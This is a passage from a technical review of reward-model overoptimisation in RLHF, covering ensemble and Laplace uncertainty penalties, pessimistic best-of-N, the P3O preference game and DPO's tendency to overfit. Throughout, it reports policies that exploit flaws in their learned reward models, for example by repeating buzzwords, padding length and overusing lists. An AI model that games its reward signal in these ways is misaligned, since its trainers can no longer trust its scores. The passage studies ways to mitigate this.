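r̃ = μ + σ²/(2β).

So this rule raises the reward as the variance grows.

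The distributionally robust rule imagines an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution Q and pays for the change:

r̃ = minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

The adversary's best choice is Q ∝ p · exp(−r/β). For a normal p, this is a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of μ − σ²/β. Its KL divergence from p is σ²/(2β²), so

r̃ = μ − σ²/β + β · σ²/(2β²) = μ − σ²/(2β).

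This rule lowers the reward as the variance grows, by exactly as much as the other raises it.

The training objective is linear in the reward, so maximising its expected value means using μ and ignoring the variance. Bayesian reasoning therefore does not favour uncertain responses. The bonus for uncertainty comes from the assumed success probability, which is convex in r, so a gamble between a high and a low reward succeeds more often than a certain reward with the same average. Hahami and colleagues call the reading of exp(r/β) as a probability informal, and it cannot be literally true here because a normal distribution has no upper limit.

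Suppose response A has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25, and response B has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01.

| Rule | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |
| Minimum of five members, on average | 0.42 | 0.78 | B |
| Mean − 1 standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |
| Bayesian, β = 1 | 1.125 | 0.905 | A |
| Robust, β = 1 | 0.875 | 0.895 | B |
| Bayesian, β = 0.1 | 2.25 | 0.95 | A |
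| Robust, β = 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.85 | B |

The robust rule prefers B whenever β is below 1.2. The effect is much larger on the policy than on the rewards, because the policy divides by β again. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β = 0.1, the mean rule produces odds of 2.7 to 1 for A, the Bayesian rule about 440,000 to 1 for A, and the robust rule about 60,000 to 1 for B.

The older rules are special cases of the robust reward. The robust reward approaches the mean as β grows and the ensemble's minimum as β shrinks. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) is the robust reward for a normal distribution. The normal assumption matters most when β is small. If eight of ten members give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2, the exact robust reward at β = 0.25 is −1.6. The normal formula gives −3.9, which is lower than any member's score.

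Hahami and colleagues recommend λ = 1/(2β) as a default that needs no tuning, but they report no experiments. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 with a KL coefficient of 0.01 in one training run, where the formula would give λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for a badly scaled variance, and they allow the two coefficients to differ, but a factor of 500 is a good reason to test the default before relying on it. Hahami and colleagues also calculate that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a typical error of about 71%. A policy that searches thousands of responses will find some on which all five agree by chance, so the optimizer's curse affects the penalty as well as the reward.

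Uncertainty shared by all responses to a prompt causes a further problem for penalties based on standard deviation. If A and B both gain a common error with variance 1, it cannot affect which is better, and a variance penalty subtracts the same extra amount from both. But the standard deviations change from 0.5 and 0.1 to 1.12 and 1.00, so the difference between the penalties falls from 0.40 to 0.11. A standard deviation penalty therefore needs a baseline, for the same reason that Zhu and colleagues' method does, to keep shared uncertainty from shrinking this difference.

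### Ensembles against a gold reward model

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most of the learned reward models had 44 million. Each ensemble had five members, trained on about 46,000 labelled pairs. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters typically agree only 60–75% of the time.

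With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three rules improved the final gold reward, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation with either kind of label. The mean overoptimised with noisy labels, because a large overestimate by one ensemble member still raises the average.

The results were weaker with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this kind of training. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members rose about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20% with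 the variance penalty. So the policy trained on the mean did drift towards responses that its reward models disagreed about.

Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace approximation in much the same way, with a 70-million-parameter reward model. In one example of overoptimisation from their paper, a policy that had undergone extreme training was asked for a company that gives back to the community, and it repeated phrases about ensuring "compliance", "integrity" and "quality". The learned model scored this response 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

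In best-of-n sampling, the gold reward of the responses chosen by an ordinary reward model eventually fell as n grew, and penalising the Laplace variance gave considerably better results. An ensemble also beat the single model, and an ensemble with Laplace penalties did better still. The results appear as curves, so the exact size of the gains is hard to state. The conclusion mentions a similar benefit in RLHF, but the abstract claims one only for best-of-n.

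Their formula for the combined method wrongly treats the members' errors as independent, so five members with a variance of 0.25 each give a standard deviation of 0.22 for the average, not 0.5. With enough members, the penalty would disappear, even though they all learned from the same comparisons. Averaging the members' variances and adding the variance between their means would avoid this.

### Errors that every member shares

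The main assumption behind using ensembles is also that their members make independent errors, and Eisenstein and colleagues tested this directly. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A *pretrain ensemble* combined models with different pretraining seeds, while a *finetune ensemble* combined models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds.

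The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest model size, accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time on both preference tasks. The comparison data did not determine what the reward should be for the responses that optimisation selects.

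Ensembles did better when they were more diverse. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, the pretrain ensemble's choices beat the starting policy's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the finetune ensemble and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was a larger reward model that may share some of their errors, since it was trained on the same data. A separate language model, not trained on those data, also rated the ensembles' choices above a single model's, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation in the policies trained by reinforcement learning. The rules for combining rewards differed little in performance. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. This conflicts with Coste and colleagues' results, possibly because random label flips produce independent errors, which taking the minimum can guard against.

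Eisenstein and colleagues then identified five habits that even a pretrain ensemble failed to prevent:

- The assistant put about half of its answers in list form, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied much longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
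- Those summaries also left out more of the numbers.

All the members rewarded these habits, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. Each member's error can be split into a shared part and an individual part. Averaging K members divides the variance of the individual part by K but does not change the shared part, and the variance between members measures only the individual part. If each part has variance 0.5, five members reduce the total from 1.0 to 0.6, and a thousand members reduce it only to 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for policies. As an ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy trained on its mean approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all possible members, at a rate of 1/√K, so the policy still converges to the wrong behaviour if that average is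 wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that dropout fails in the same way, because it may also underestimate uncertainty far from the data. A Laplace variance does grow with distance, but that may not be enough to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. Suppose a linear reward model estimates that each unit of extra length adds 1.0 to the reward, with a standard error of 0.1. For L extra units, a penalty of two standard deviations leaves a reward of 0.8L, so longer responses always score higher. A penalty of five times the variance leaves L − 0.05L², which peaks at L = 10. Yang and colleagues found the variance penalty perhaps slightly better, but mainly at low KL, where by this argument the two penalties should differ little. Neither penalty corrects the mistaken assumption that a trend among ordinary lengths continues indefinitely.

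### Testing the uncertainty estimates themselves

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods on the same data: an ensemble of output layers, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout, and a Laplace approximation on a single linear output layer. It trains them on preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tests them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Its main score increases with confident correct predictions and decreases with confident wrong ones. A prediction is confident if the two responses' reward intervals do not overlap.

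The linear Laplace method scores best in most settings, but it scores below the output-layer ensemble on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model matters more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the network frozen do much better on a network already fine-tuned as a reward model than on a general language model. Most earlier studies started from general models, so they may have understated how well these methods work. Larger models bring diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

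The linear method as tested omits the weights p(1 − p) from the curvature, which reduces the computation needed for updates. Because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, this overstates the information in the comparisons at least fourfold and makes standard deviations too small by a factor of two or more wherever the data outweigh the prior. A scaling constant can correct a uniform error of this kind, but it cannot restore the difference between close comparisons and lopsided ones, which are less informative.

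*RewardUQ* deliberately stops before policy training, so it shows how well the estimates work on benchmark responses, not on responses that a policy has found by optimising against them. A formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues offers a cheap way to bridge the gap. If a policy is optimal for reward r̃, its gain in true reward over the reference policy is

Cov(true reward, exp(r̃/β) / E[exp(r̃/β)]),

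with both the covariance and the expectation taken over the reference policy's responses. A developer with a trusted gold score could therefore compare the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty on one set of sampled responses, without training any policies. Small values of β need more samples, because a few responses then carry most of the weight.

### Choosing the response with the best lower bound

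Pessimism is easy to apply to best-of-N sampling because the policy itself does not change. Best-of-N is also a powerful optimiser. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests on summarisation and safety, it came close to the highest possible reward at every KL distance, while PPO and direct preference optimisation fell well short. These rewards were the reward model's own scores, so best-of-N is presumably just as efficient at finding the model's errors.

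Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive a lower bound for each response and pick the response with the highest one. They assume that everyone shares the same linear reward but that some people judge more reliably. A rater with characteristics x prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(x) · (r(A) − r(B)))).

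At a reward gap of 1, a rater with m = 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and a rater with m = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. The method alternately improves the reward weights and m. Unlike DPL, it does not account for legitimate differences in values. If income were among the rater characteristics in the college-admissions example, the model could fit the low-income students' votes only by giving them a negative m, which Liu and colleagues interpret as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior".

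For a response with features z, the lower bound is

r̂ − q · √(zᵀSz / n),

where n is the number of comparisons, S is the estimated covariance of the reward weights (scaled by n), and q sets the confidence level. This is also the response's lowest reward over a confidence ellipsoid, the construction that Zhu and colleagues used for policies. Liu and colleagues prove that the chosen response's expected shortfall from the best candidate shrinks as 1/√n, with a constant that depends on how well the data cover the best responses. The guarantee requires the ellipsoid to contain all the weights at once. With the 2,048 weights in their experiment, 95% confidence needs a q of about 46, while an ordinary 95% interval for one response uses 1.96.

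They took 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and trained the model on 80% of them, or about 33,800. Another language model then wrote 128 responses to each of 805 prompts, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the chosen ones:

| N | Ordinary best-of-N | Pessimistic best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
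| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism scores higher in every row, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Counting three other variants of best-of-N, it scores higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are no error bars and the comparisons reuse the same prompts and responses. Pessimism did not stop overoptimisation, as the score fell by about 17% between N = 40 and N = 128 with either method.

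One likely reason is that the penalty barely differs between responses. Liu and colleagues give two examples of 95% intervals for the difference in reward between two answers. The estimated differences are 0.02 and 1.55, yet both intervals extend 1.16 either side. If most responses have nearly the same uncertainty, subtracting it hardly changes their order.

The missing baseline would explain this. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two answers' rewards because different language models wrote the answers independently. But both reward estimates use the same fitted weights, so their errors are correlated, and whatever the two answers have in common should cancel. The variance of the difference is (z_A − z_B)ᵀS(z_A − z_B)/n, which can be far smaller than the sum. The wide intervals also make the test indecisive. When Liu and colleagues compared two language models on the 805 prompts,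 counting a prompt as a tie if the interval included zero, one model's wins exceeded its losses by only six. Measuring each candidate's uncertainty relative to a typical response to the same prompt would remove the shared part, and might give pessimism more influence on the choice.

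## Pessimism without a reward function: preference games and P3O

Every method so far gives each response a reward and predicts comparisons from the difference between two rewards. A *preference model* has no rewards; it takes a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and outputs p(y, y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Its only built-in constraint is that p(y, y′) + p(y′, y) = 1. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) work out how to be pessimistic with such a model in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*.

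### Preferences that no reward can express

A population's preferences can form a cycle even if no individual's do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses and three equally common types of people. Each type has a preference on only one pair and picks at random on the other two. Type 1 prefers y2 to y1, type 2 prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 prefers y3 to y2. Each of these preferences gets two-thirds of the population's votes, so the population prefers y2 to y1, y1 to y3, and y3 to y2.

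Bradley–Terry rewards cannot reproduce this. If people compare all pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same reward and the model predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. If type 1 falls to 30.3% of the population and the other two types rise equally, y1 gets a slightly higher reward than the others. A policy that maximises reward then always gives y1, even though y2 beats it 65% of the time. If type 1 became slightly more common instead, the policy would always give y2.

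The extra flexibility makes a general preference model harder to learn from few comparisons. For 1,000 responses, Bradley–Terry has 999 reward differences to learn, while a general preference model has 499,500 separate probabilities. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C 88% of the time, whereas a general preference model allows any probability for A against C. A neural network shares information between similar pairs, but gaps in the data still matter more than they do when learning rewards.

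### A game between two policies

Without rewards, the "best" policy needs a new definition. Munos and colleagues use a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the payoff is the probability that the first policy's response wins:

maximise over π: minimum over π′ of p(π, π′).

The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) notes that voting theorists have studied the same solution since the 1960s under the name *minimax winner*.

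In the three-response cycle, each response has a probability of one third at equilibrium. When type 1 falls to 30.3%, the equilibrium shifts only slightly, to about 34.8% each for y1 and y2 and 30.3% for y3.

In practice both players also pay a KL penalty:

p(π, π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Munos and colleagues prove that this version has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies that equilibrium as the *quantal response equilibrium*, which economists use to describe players who sometimes make mistakes.

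### How pessimism goes wrong in a game

The preference function p is itself an estimate. The obvious pessimistic approach is to collect every p that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the MLE, and to assume the worst about both p and the opponent:

maximise over π: minimum over π′ and plausible p of p(π, π′).

Gupta and colleagues show with three responses how this can fail. The data make it certain that y1 beats y2, but nobody has compared y3 with anything, so any win probability for y3 is plausible. Without the KL penalties, if the opponent plays y1 and y1 always beats y3, the policy scores only when it also plays y1 and ties, so its win probability is at most π(y1)/2. If the opponent plays y3 and y3 always wins, the policy's win probability is π(y3)/2. The policy best protects itself against both cases by playing y1 and y3 half the time each, which guarantees a win probability of 1/4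 but means that nobody has judged half of its responses.

The problem gets worse as the number of unjudged responses grows. With 999 of them instead of one, the same reasoning gives y1 and each unjudged response a probability of 0.1%. If y1 is better than all of them, a policy that always plays y1 beats this "cautious" policy 99.95% of the time.

Pessimism about rewards has the opposite effect and steers the policy away from unjudged responses. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to non-transitive preferences, but that is only part of the explanation. The same calculation works even if every plausible p comes from Bradley–Terry rewards, since y3's reward could be far above or far below y1's. The problem arises because the opponent is free to play unjudged responses. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic MLE avoids it by comparing every policy with a fixed baseline. When preferences are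 cyclic, though, beating one baseline is weak evidence of how a policy would do against other opponents, so a fixed baseline can't adequately replace the game.

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proves that finding a game's equilibrium requires *unilateral coverage*, meaning that the data must cover matches between the equilibrium policy and everything an opponent might play. With a single agent, covering one good policy is enough, as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) points out. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this weaker condition is not enough for general preferences either. No preference dataset for a language model comes close to unilateral coverage, because there are far too many possible responses.

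### Restricting the opponent

Gupta and colleagues respond by changing the goal. Their *restricted Nash* policy only has to do well against opponents that the data cover. A set of policies counts as covered if, for any two of its members π and π′ and any two plausible preference functions p₁ and p₂,

E over π, π′ of (p₁ − p₂)² ≤ C · E over the data of (p₁ − p₂)².

Plausible preference functions can disagree only somewhat more about matches between covered policies than about pairs like those in the data. A policy is covered if it never gives a response more than √C times as often as the policy that produced the data. In the three-response example, the opponent can no longer play y3, so always playing y1 guarantees a win probability of 1/2 and is the best choice.

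Leaving the KL penalties aside, and provided the true preferences are among the plausible ones, the restricted Nash policy beats any covered policy with probability at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε),

where ε is the largest average disagreement between plausible preference functions on pairs from the data. If ε is 0.0001, the guarantee is 46% against policies that at most double any response's probability, and 30% against those that raise it up to tenfold. At 25-fold, it falls to zero. The result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' impossibility proof because it promises nothing against policies that the data do not cover.

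### P3O: training the preference model as an adversary

The restricted objective is too hard to compute for a language model, so Gupta and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O).

They start by replacing the strict limit on the opponent with a KL penalty. It ties the opponent to π_mix, a distribution proportional to π_ref^(1−α) · π_data^α, where π_data is the policy that produced the data. For a given p, the opponent's best reply then has an exact solution, which leaves the policy with a payoff of

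−β log E[exp(−p(π, y)/β)], with y drawn from π_mix.

This has the same form as Hahami and colleagues' robust reward, except that the expectation is over the opponent's responses instead of over possible rewards.

Because the logarithm is outside the expectation, small batches give biased gradients. P3O therefore uses a *variational upper bound*. For any opponent q, the payoff above is at most

E[p(π, y)] + β · KL(q ‖ π_mix), with y drawn from q,

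and the two are equal when q is the opponent's best reply. P3O does not search for the best reply. It uses a moving average of the policy's own past versions, mixed with π_data if α is above zero. This is cheap, but a weaker opponent makes the policy look better than its worst case, and raising an upper bound need not raise the quantity underneath. The guarantee for the restricted Nash policy therefore does not carry over to P3O.

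The last approximation replaces the set of plausible preference functions with a penalty for departing from the MLE on pairs like those in the data. The full objective is

p(π, opponent) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · E over the data of KL(p_MLE ‖ p).

The policy maximises this and the preference model minimises it. (The paper prints a minus sign before λ, which would reward the preference model for contradicting the data, so it is probably a misprint.) Each training step has four parts:

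1. The policy and the opponent respond to a batch of prompts.
2. A gradient step changes the policy so that it wins more often under the current preference model.
3. Another gradient step changes the preference model so that the policy wins less often, while the λ term holds its predictions on the data near the MLE.
4. The moving average takes in the new policy with a weight of 0.25%.

To see how this creates pessimism, take a pair for which the MLE says that y beats y′ 80% of the time, and suppose the preference model can adjust each pair separately. Let d be the pair's share of the data, and let m be how much more often the policy plays y against y′ than the other way round. Setting the derivative to zero gives

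p_MLE − p = (m / (λd)) · p(1 − p).

With λ = 32, the win probability falls from 80% to 79.5% if m = d, to 74% if m = 10d, and to 24% if m = 100d. If the pair never appears in the data, the probability falls to zero, whereas a symmetric prior would put it at 50%. A real network cannot adjust each pair separately, so it can lower its prediction for an unfamiliar pair only if its predictions on the data stay mostly intact. A new response that closely resembles well-judged ones should therefore keep most of its win probability.

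The formula also has two weaknesses. First, the adversary has no effect when the policy and the opponent are identical, because m is then zero. With α = 0, the opponent is an average over roughly the last 400 steps, so P3O mainly resists recent changes and may do little to prevent a slow drift. Second, the formula includes each pair's share of the data but not the total number of comparisons, so the pessimism will not fade as comparisons accumulate unless someone raises λ.

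*Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization* (PRPO) is the version that computes p from a reward model using Bradley–Terry, and its adversarial step changes the rewards. If its payoff were the difference in rewards rather than the win probability, it would be close to FREEHAND with a penalty instead of the strict limit. But the win probability levels off as the reward gap grows. Widening the gap from 5 to 10 raises it by less than one percentage point, so the policy gains little from extreme rewards even without an adversary.

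### Summaries and assistant replies

Gupta and colleagues first used brute force to solve small games with three responses, using 500 comparisons in which the third response, y3, was rarely sampled. The restricted objective did well when y3 was very rare and was in fact worse than the others. When y3 was better, ordinary Nash could outperform it with even a little data. The search used the smallest set of plausible preferences that contained the true ones, a set nobody could identify in practice.

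The next two experiments used language models. For summarizing Reddit posts, the policy had 770 million parameters, the preference and reward models had 3 billion, and training ran for 20,000 steps. For Anthropic's dataset of helpful-assistant dialogues, all the models had 8 billion parameters and the training curves cover 10,000 steps.

The main baselines were direct preference optimisation (DPO), Nash-EMA and REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm that here maximised a fixed reward model. Like P3O, Nash-EMA, from Munos and colleagues, trains the policy against a moving average of itself, but its preference model is fixed. Comparing the two therefore comes closest to testing the adversary alone, though Nash-EMA is not the strongest baseline of its kind. In its own paper's summarisation test, the final policies of two Nash-EMA runs beat reward-based RLHF only 47% and 32% of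 the time. The best run of Nash-MD, the paper's other algorithm, beat it 60% of the time.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, compared each policy's responses with the reference policy's. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for one position.

On summaries, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates than all three baselines and did not decline with further training, while DPO got substantially worse. P3O did better than PRPO. REINFORCE did better than the pessimistic methods according to the model used to train it, but worse according to Gemini. With a weak KL penalty (β of 0.01 or 0.001), REINFORCE overoptimised, and its win rate under the training model stayed near 100% while Gemini's ratings kept falling.

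On assistant replies, Nash-EMA did about as well as the pessimistic methods, but its responses and REINFORCE's were 40–50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE put nearly every answer in list form and Nash-EMA more than half, while P3O and PRPO stayed closer to the data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even their best ensembles still overused lists, so this result is encouraging for the adversarial approach. On summaries, P3O and PRPO settled at about the average length of the preferred summaries in the data, while all three baselines produced longer ones.

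These results are stronger evidence about the adversary than about the restricted Nash idea. The language-model experiments set α to zero, on the grounds that the reference policy was similar to π_data, and set β to 0.00001, which leaves almost no KL penalty on either player. The use of the policy's own past versions probably kept the opponent from playing strange responses.

### What Gemini's ratings can show

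An automatic evaluator is useful here because it was not trained on the same comparisons as the models used in training. If a policy exploits an error specific to its reward model, Gemini is unlikely to have the same error, so its ratings of the policy should fall, as they did for REINFORCE. Gemini can also rate thousands of responses at every stage of training, which would be very expensive with human raters.

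Results from the prompted judge cannot show that people would agree, and they depend on the judge's instructions. For summaries, the prompt described a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries", which favours P3O and PRPO because their summaries were shorter. For assistant replies, the original prompt asked only which response was more helpful. When Gupta and colleagues changed it to ask for replies that were helpful but not overly verbose, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA. The policies had not changed, so at least part of their measured advantage depends on how much the rater values brevity.

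A rater who likes short summaries may also miss what they leave out. In one printed example, a runner asks about pelvic and knee pain a year after having a baby. The P3O and PRPO summaries omit the birth, which a doctor would want to know, while Nash-EMA's longer summary includes it. One hand-picked example is weak evidence, but human ratings of completeness and accuracy would show whether such omissions are common.

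Gupta and colleagues also used Gemini's ratings to choose each method's settings and best checkpoint. For summaries, they list seven values of β for each baseline, but seven values of λ, five of α and two learning rates for P3O and PRPO, or up to 70 combinations. Trying more combinations gives a method more chances of a lucky score, so the steady ratings over thousands of steps are better evidence for pessimism than any single peak rating.

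### Is a KL penalty a substitute for pessimism?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is blunt because it measures how far the policy has moved and doesn't account for where the preference model is unsure. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses 1% of the time, and people have judged hundreds of responses like the first but none like the second. Moving all the probability to either response incurs the same penalty, 4.6β. A β large enough to protect against errors on the second response therefore also discourages a well-supported improvement on the first.

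Zhu and colleagues are more favourable to regularisation, which they suggested as a substitute where their own method is impractical. They say that it keeps the policy within the coverage of the data and that their analysis provides a rationale for it. This is a remark, not a theorem, but their own penalty makes it possible to check. Suppose that each response has its own feature, both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy, and the reference policy is the baseline. With plenty of data, their penalty is then R · √(χ²/2), where

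χ² = Σ (π(y) − π_ref(y))² / π_ref(y)

is the *chi-squared divergence*. In this case a regulariser implements pessimism exactly, but it is not the KL divergence. The table compares the two for a policy that always gives the same response.

| Reference policy's probability of the response | KL divergence | √(χ²/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 70.7 |

Going from 1% to 0.01% makes the possible error ten times as large but only doubles the KL divergence. The KL penalty is therefore too weak for rare responses, too strong for common ones, or both. R also shrinks as comparisons accumulate, while β stays the same unless someone changes it. Huang and colleagues also argue, more generally, that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overoptimisation and that chi-squared regularisation provides the missing pessimism.

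Even the chi-squared divergence measures uncertainty well only if the reference policy resembles the source of the data, and it treats a new response as unknown even when that response closely resembles familiar ones. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) argues that staying close to the initial model does not in general give enough pessimism, and it applies this criticism to a chi-squared method too. P3O's adversary can in principle do better because it learns from the content of the responses.

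Experiments mostly support the critics of KL regularisation. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) found several cases in which KL-regularised training raised the learned reward while the true reward fell. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies on a pessimistic reward with no KL penalty, avoided overoptimisation, and found good policies that a KL penalty would have excluded because they were far from the reference policy. However, Coste and colleagues' pessimistic ensembles needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation with PPO.

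Gupta and colleagues describe P3O's KL measurements inconsistently. The main text says that on summaries REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy than P3O and PRPO did, even as its summaries grew too long. That would be strong evidence that distance from the reference policy is a poor guide to overoptimisation. But the caption of the relevant figure says that the pessimistic methods consistently had the lower KL divergence. In that case, pessimism and staying close to the reference policy went together, and the experiment would not separate their effects.

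A KL penalty is a crude form of pessimism that works best when the reference policy produced the data and the learned policy does not need to move far from it. It works poorly when good responses are rare under the reference policy but well represented in the comparisons.

### The cost of an adversary

A KL penalty takes little compute because it needs only the reference policy's probabilities, whereas P3O has to train the preference model alongside the policy. This raises the number of trained parameters from 0.77 billion to about 3.8 billion in the summarisation experiment and doubles it in the assistant experiment. The moving-average opponent also requires another copy of the policy, which has to generate its own responses.

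P3O hardly needs β, but it adds two other settings to tune, λ and a learning rate for the preference model. If λ is too small, the comparisons barely constrain the adversary, and if it is too large, P3O behaves much like Nash-EMA. The best λ was 32 for summaries and 64 for assistant replies. Since 64 was the largest value tried for replies, a larger one might have worked better. Alternating gradient steps between two neural networks is also not generally guaranteed to converge, although the training curves show no sign of this problem.

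For a small model or a single round of best-of-N sampling, a measure of unfamiliarity that takes less compute may be enough. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts *random network distillation*, which trains one network to copy another, randomly initialised network on familiar inputs. Large copying errors then indicate unfamiliar inputs. The paper's proof that penalising these errors improves on ordinary best-of-N covers only a deliberately simplified setting.

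## Direct preference optimisation: why it overfits and how pessimism is added

P3O trains a preference model alongside the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling of responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) reports that, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than RLHF with PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. But DPO is no more cautious than maximum likelihood, and it lacks an accidental safeguard that a separate reward model provides.

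### How the policy replaces the reward

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, now with its normalising constant Z(x) written out:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

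The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, the reward gap is βh, where

h = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

This h is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the winner's odds against the loser. Putting βh into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the DPO loss for one comparison, −log σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function.

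The policy's log-ratio to the reference, times β, is therefore an *implicit reward*. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has an equivalent of this form, so DPO can fit anything that a reward model could. Each training step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight proportional to the predicted chance that the loser would win.

### One vote and an infinite log-ratio

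Suppose people have compared A and B once, and A won. The loss −log σ(βh) keeps falling as h grows, so no finite h minimises it, and the optimal policy never produces B. This is the same problem as the infinite estimate for an unbeaten item, but it now affects the policy directly. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that raising β does not help, because the optimum is the same for every β. The KL penalty that β is supposed to control therefore has no effect on the optimum.

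Unanimous results are normal in sparse data. A single comparison is always unanimous, and even if people prefer A 80% of the time, there is a 52% chance that three comparisons all agree. In one of Azar and colleagues' tests, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. DPO learned to always choose A at every β they tried.

Standard RLHF has the same problem in theory, but in practice early stopping and weight penalties limit how large its learned rewards become. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the final policy near the reference policy, and that DPO loses this protection because it does not train a separate reward model.

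### A finite target

Azar and colleagues trace the failure to the quantity that DPO maximises. When Bradley–Terry holds, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average of log(p/(1 − p)) minus the KL penalty, where p is a response's chance of beating another. Raising p from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to log(p/(1 − p)), while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. *Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) replaces log(p/(1 − p)) with p, which cannot overwhelm the KL penalty because it never exceeds 1.

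In the IPO loss, each comparison counts twice. As "A against B" it has the label 1 and a target of h = 1/β, and as "B against A" it has the label 0 and a target of h = 0. The sum of the squared errors is smallest halfway between the targets, so the loss amounts to

(h − 1/(2β))².

The table shows how much each method multiplies A's odds against B after A's single win. The two middle columns show DPO before it reaches the optimum.

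| β | DPO, when it predicts a 99% win rate | DPO, when it predicts 99.99% | DPO's optimum | IPO's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 | infinite | 1.05 |
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | infinite | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁴⁰ | infinite | 148 |

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) treats DPO and IPO as one family of methods that differ only in the function they apply to the log-ratio.

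IPO limits the effect of a vote but does not account for how many votes there are. If A has w wins and l losses against B, the optimum is

βh = (w − l) / (2(w + l)).

This is 0.5 for both a 1–0 and a 1,000–0 record, and 0.1 for 60–40, so a single win still moves the policy five times as far, in log-odds, as a 60–40 majority. With a prior, 1–0 and 1,000–0 would give very different results.

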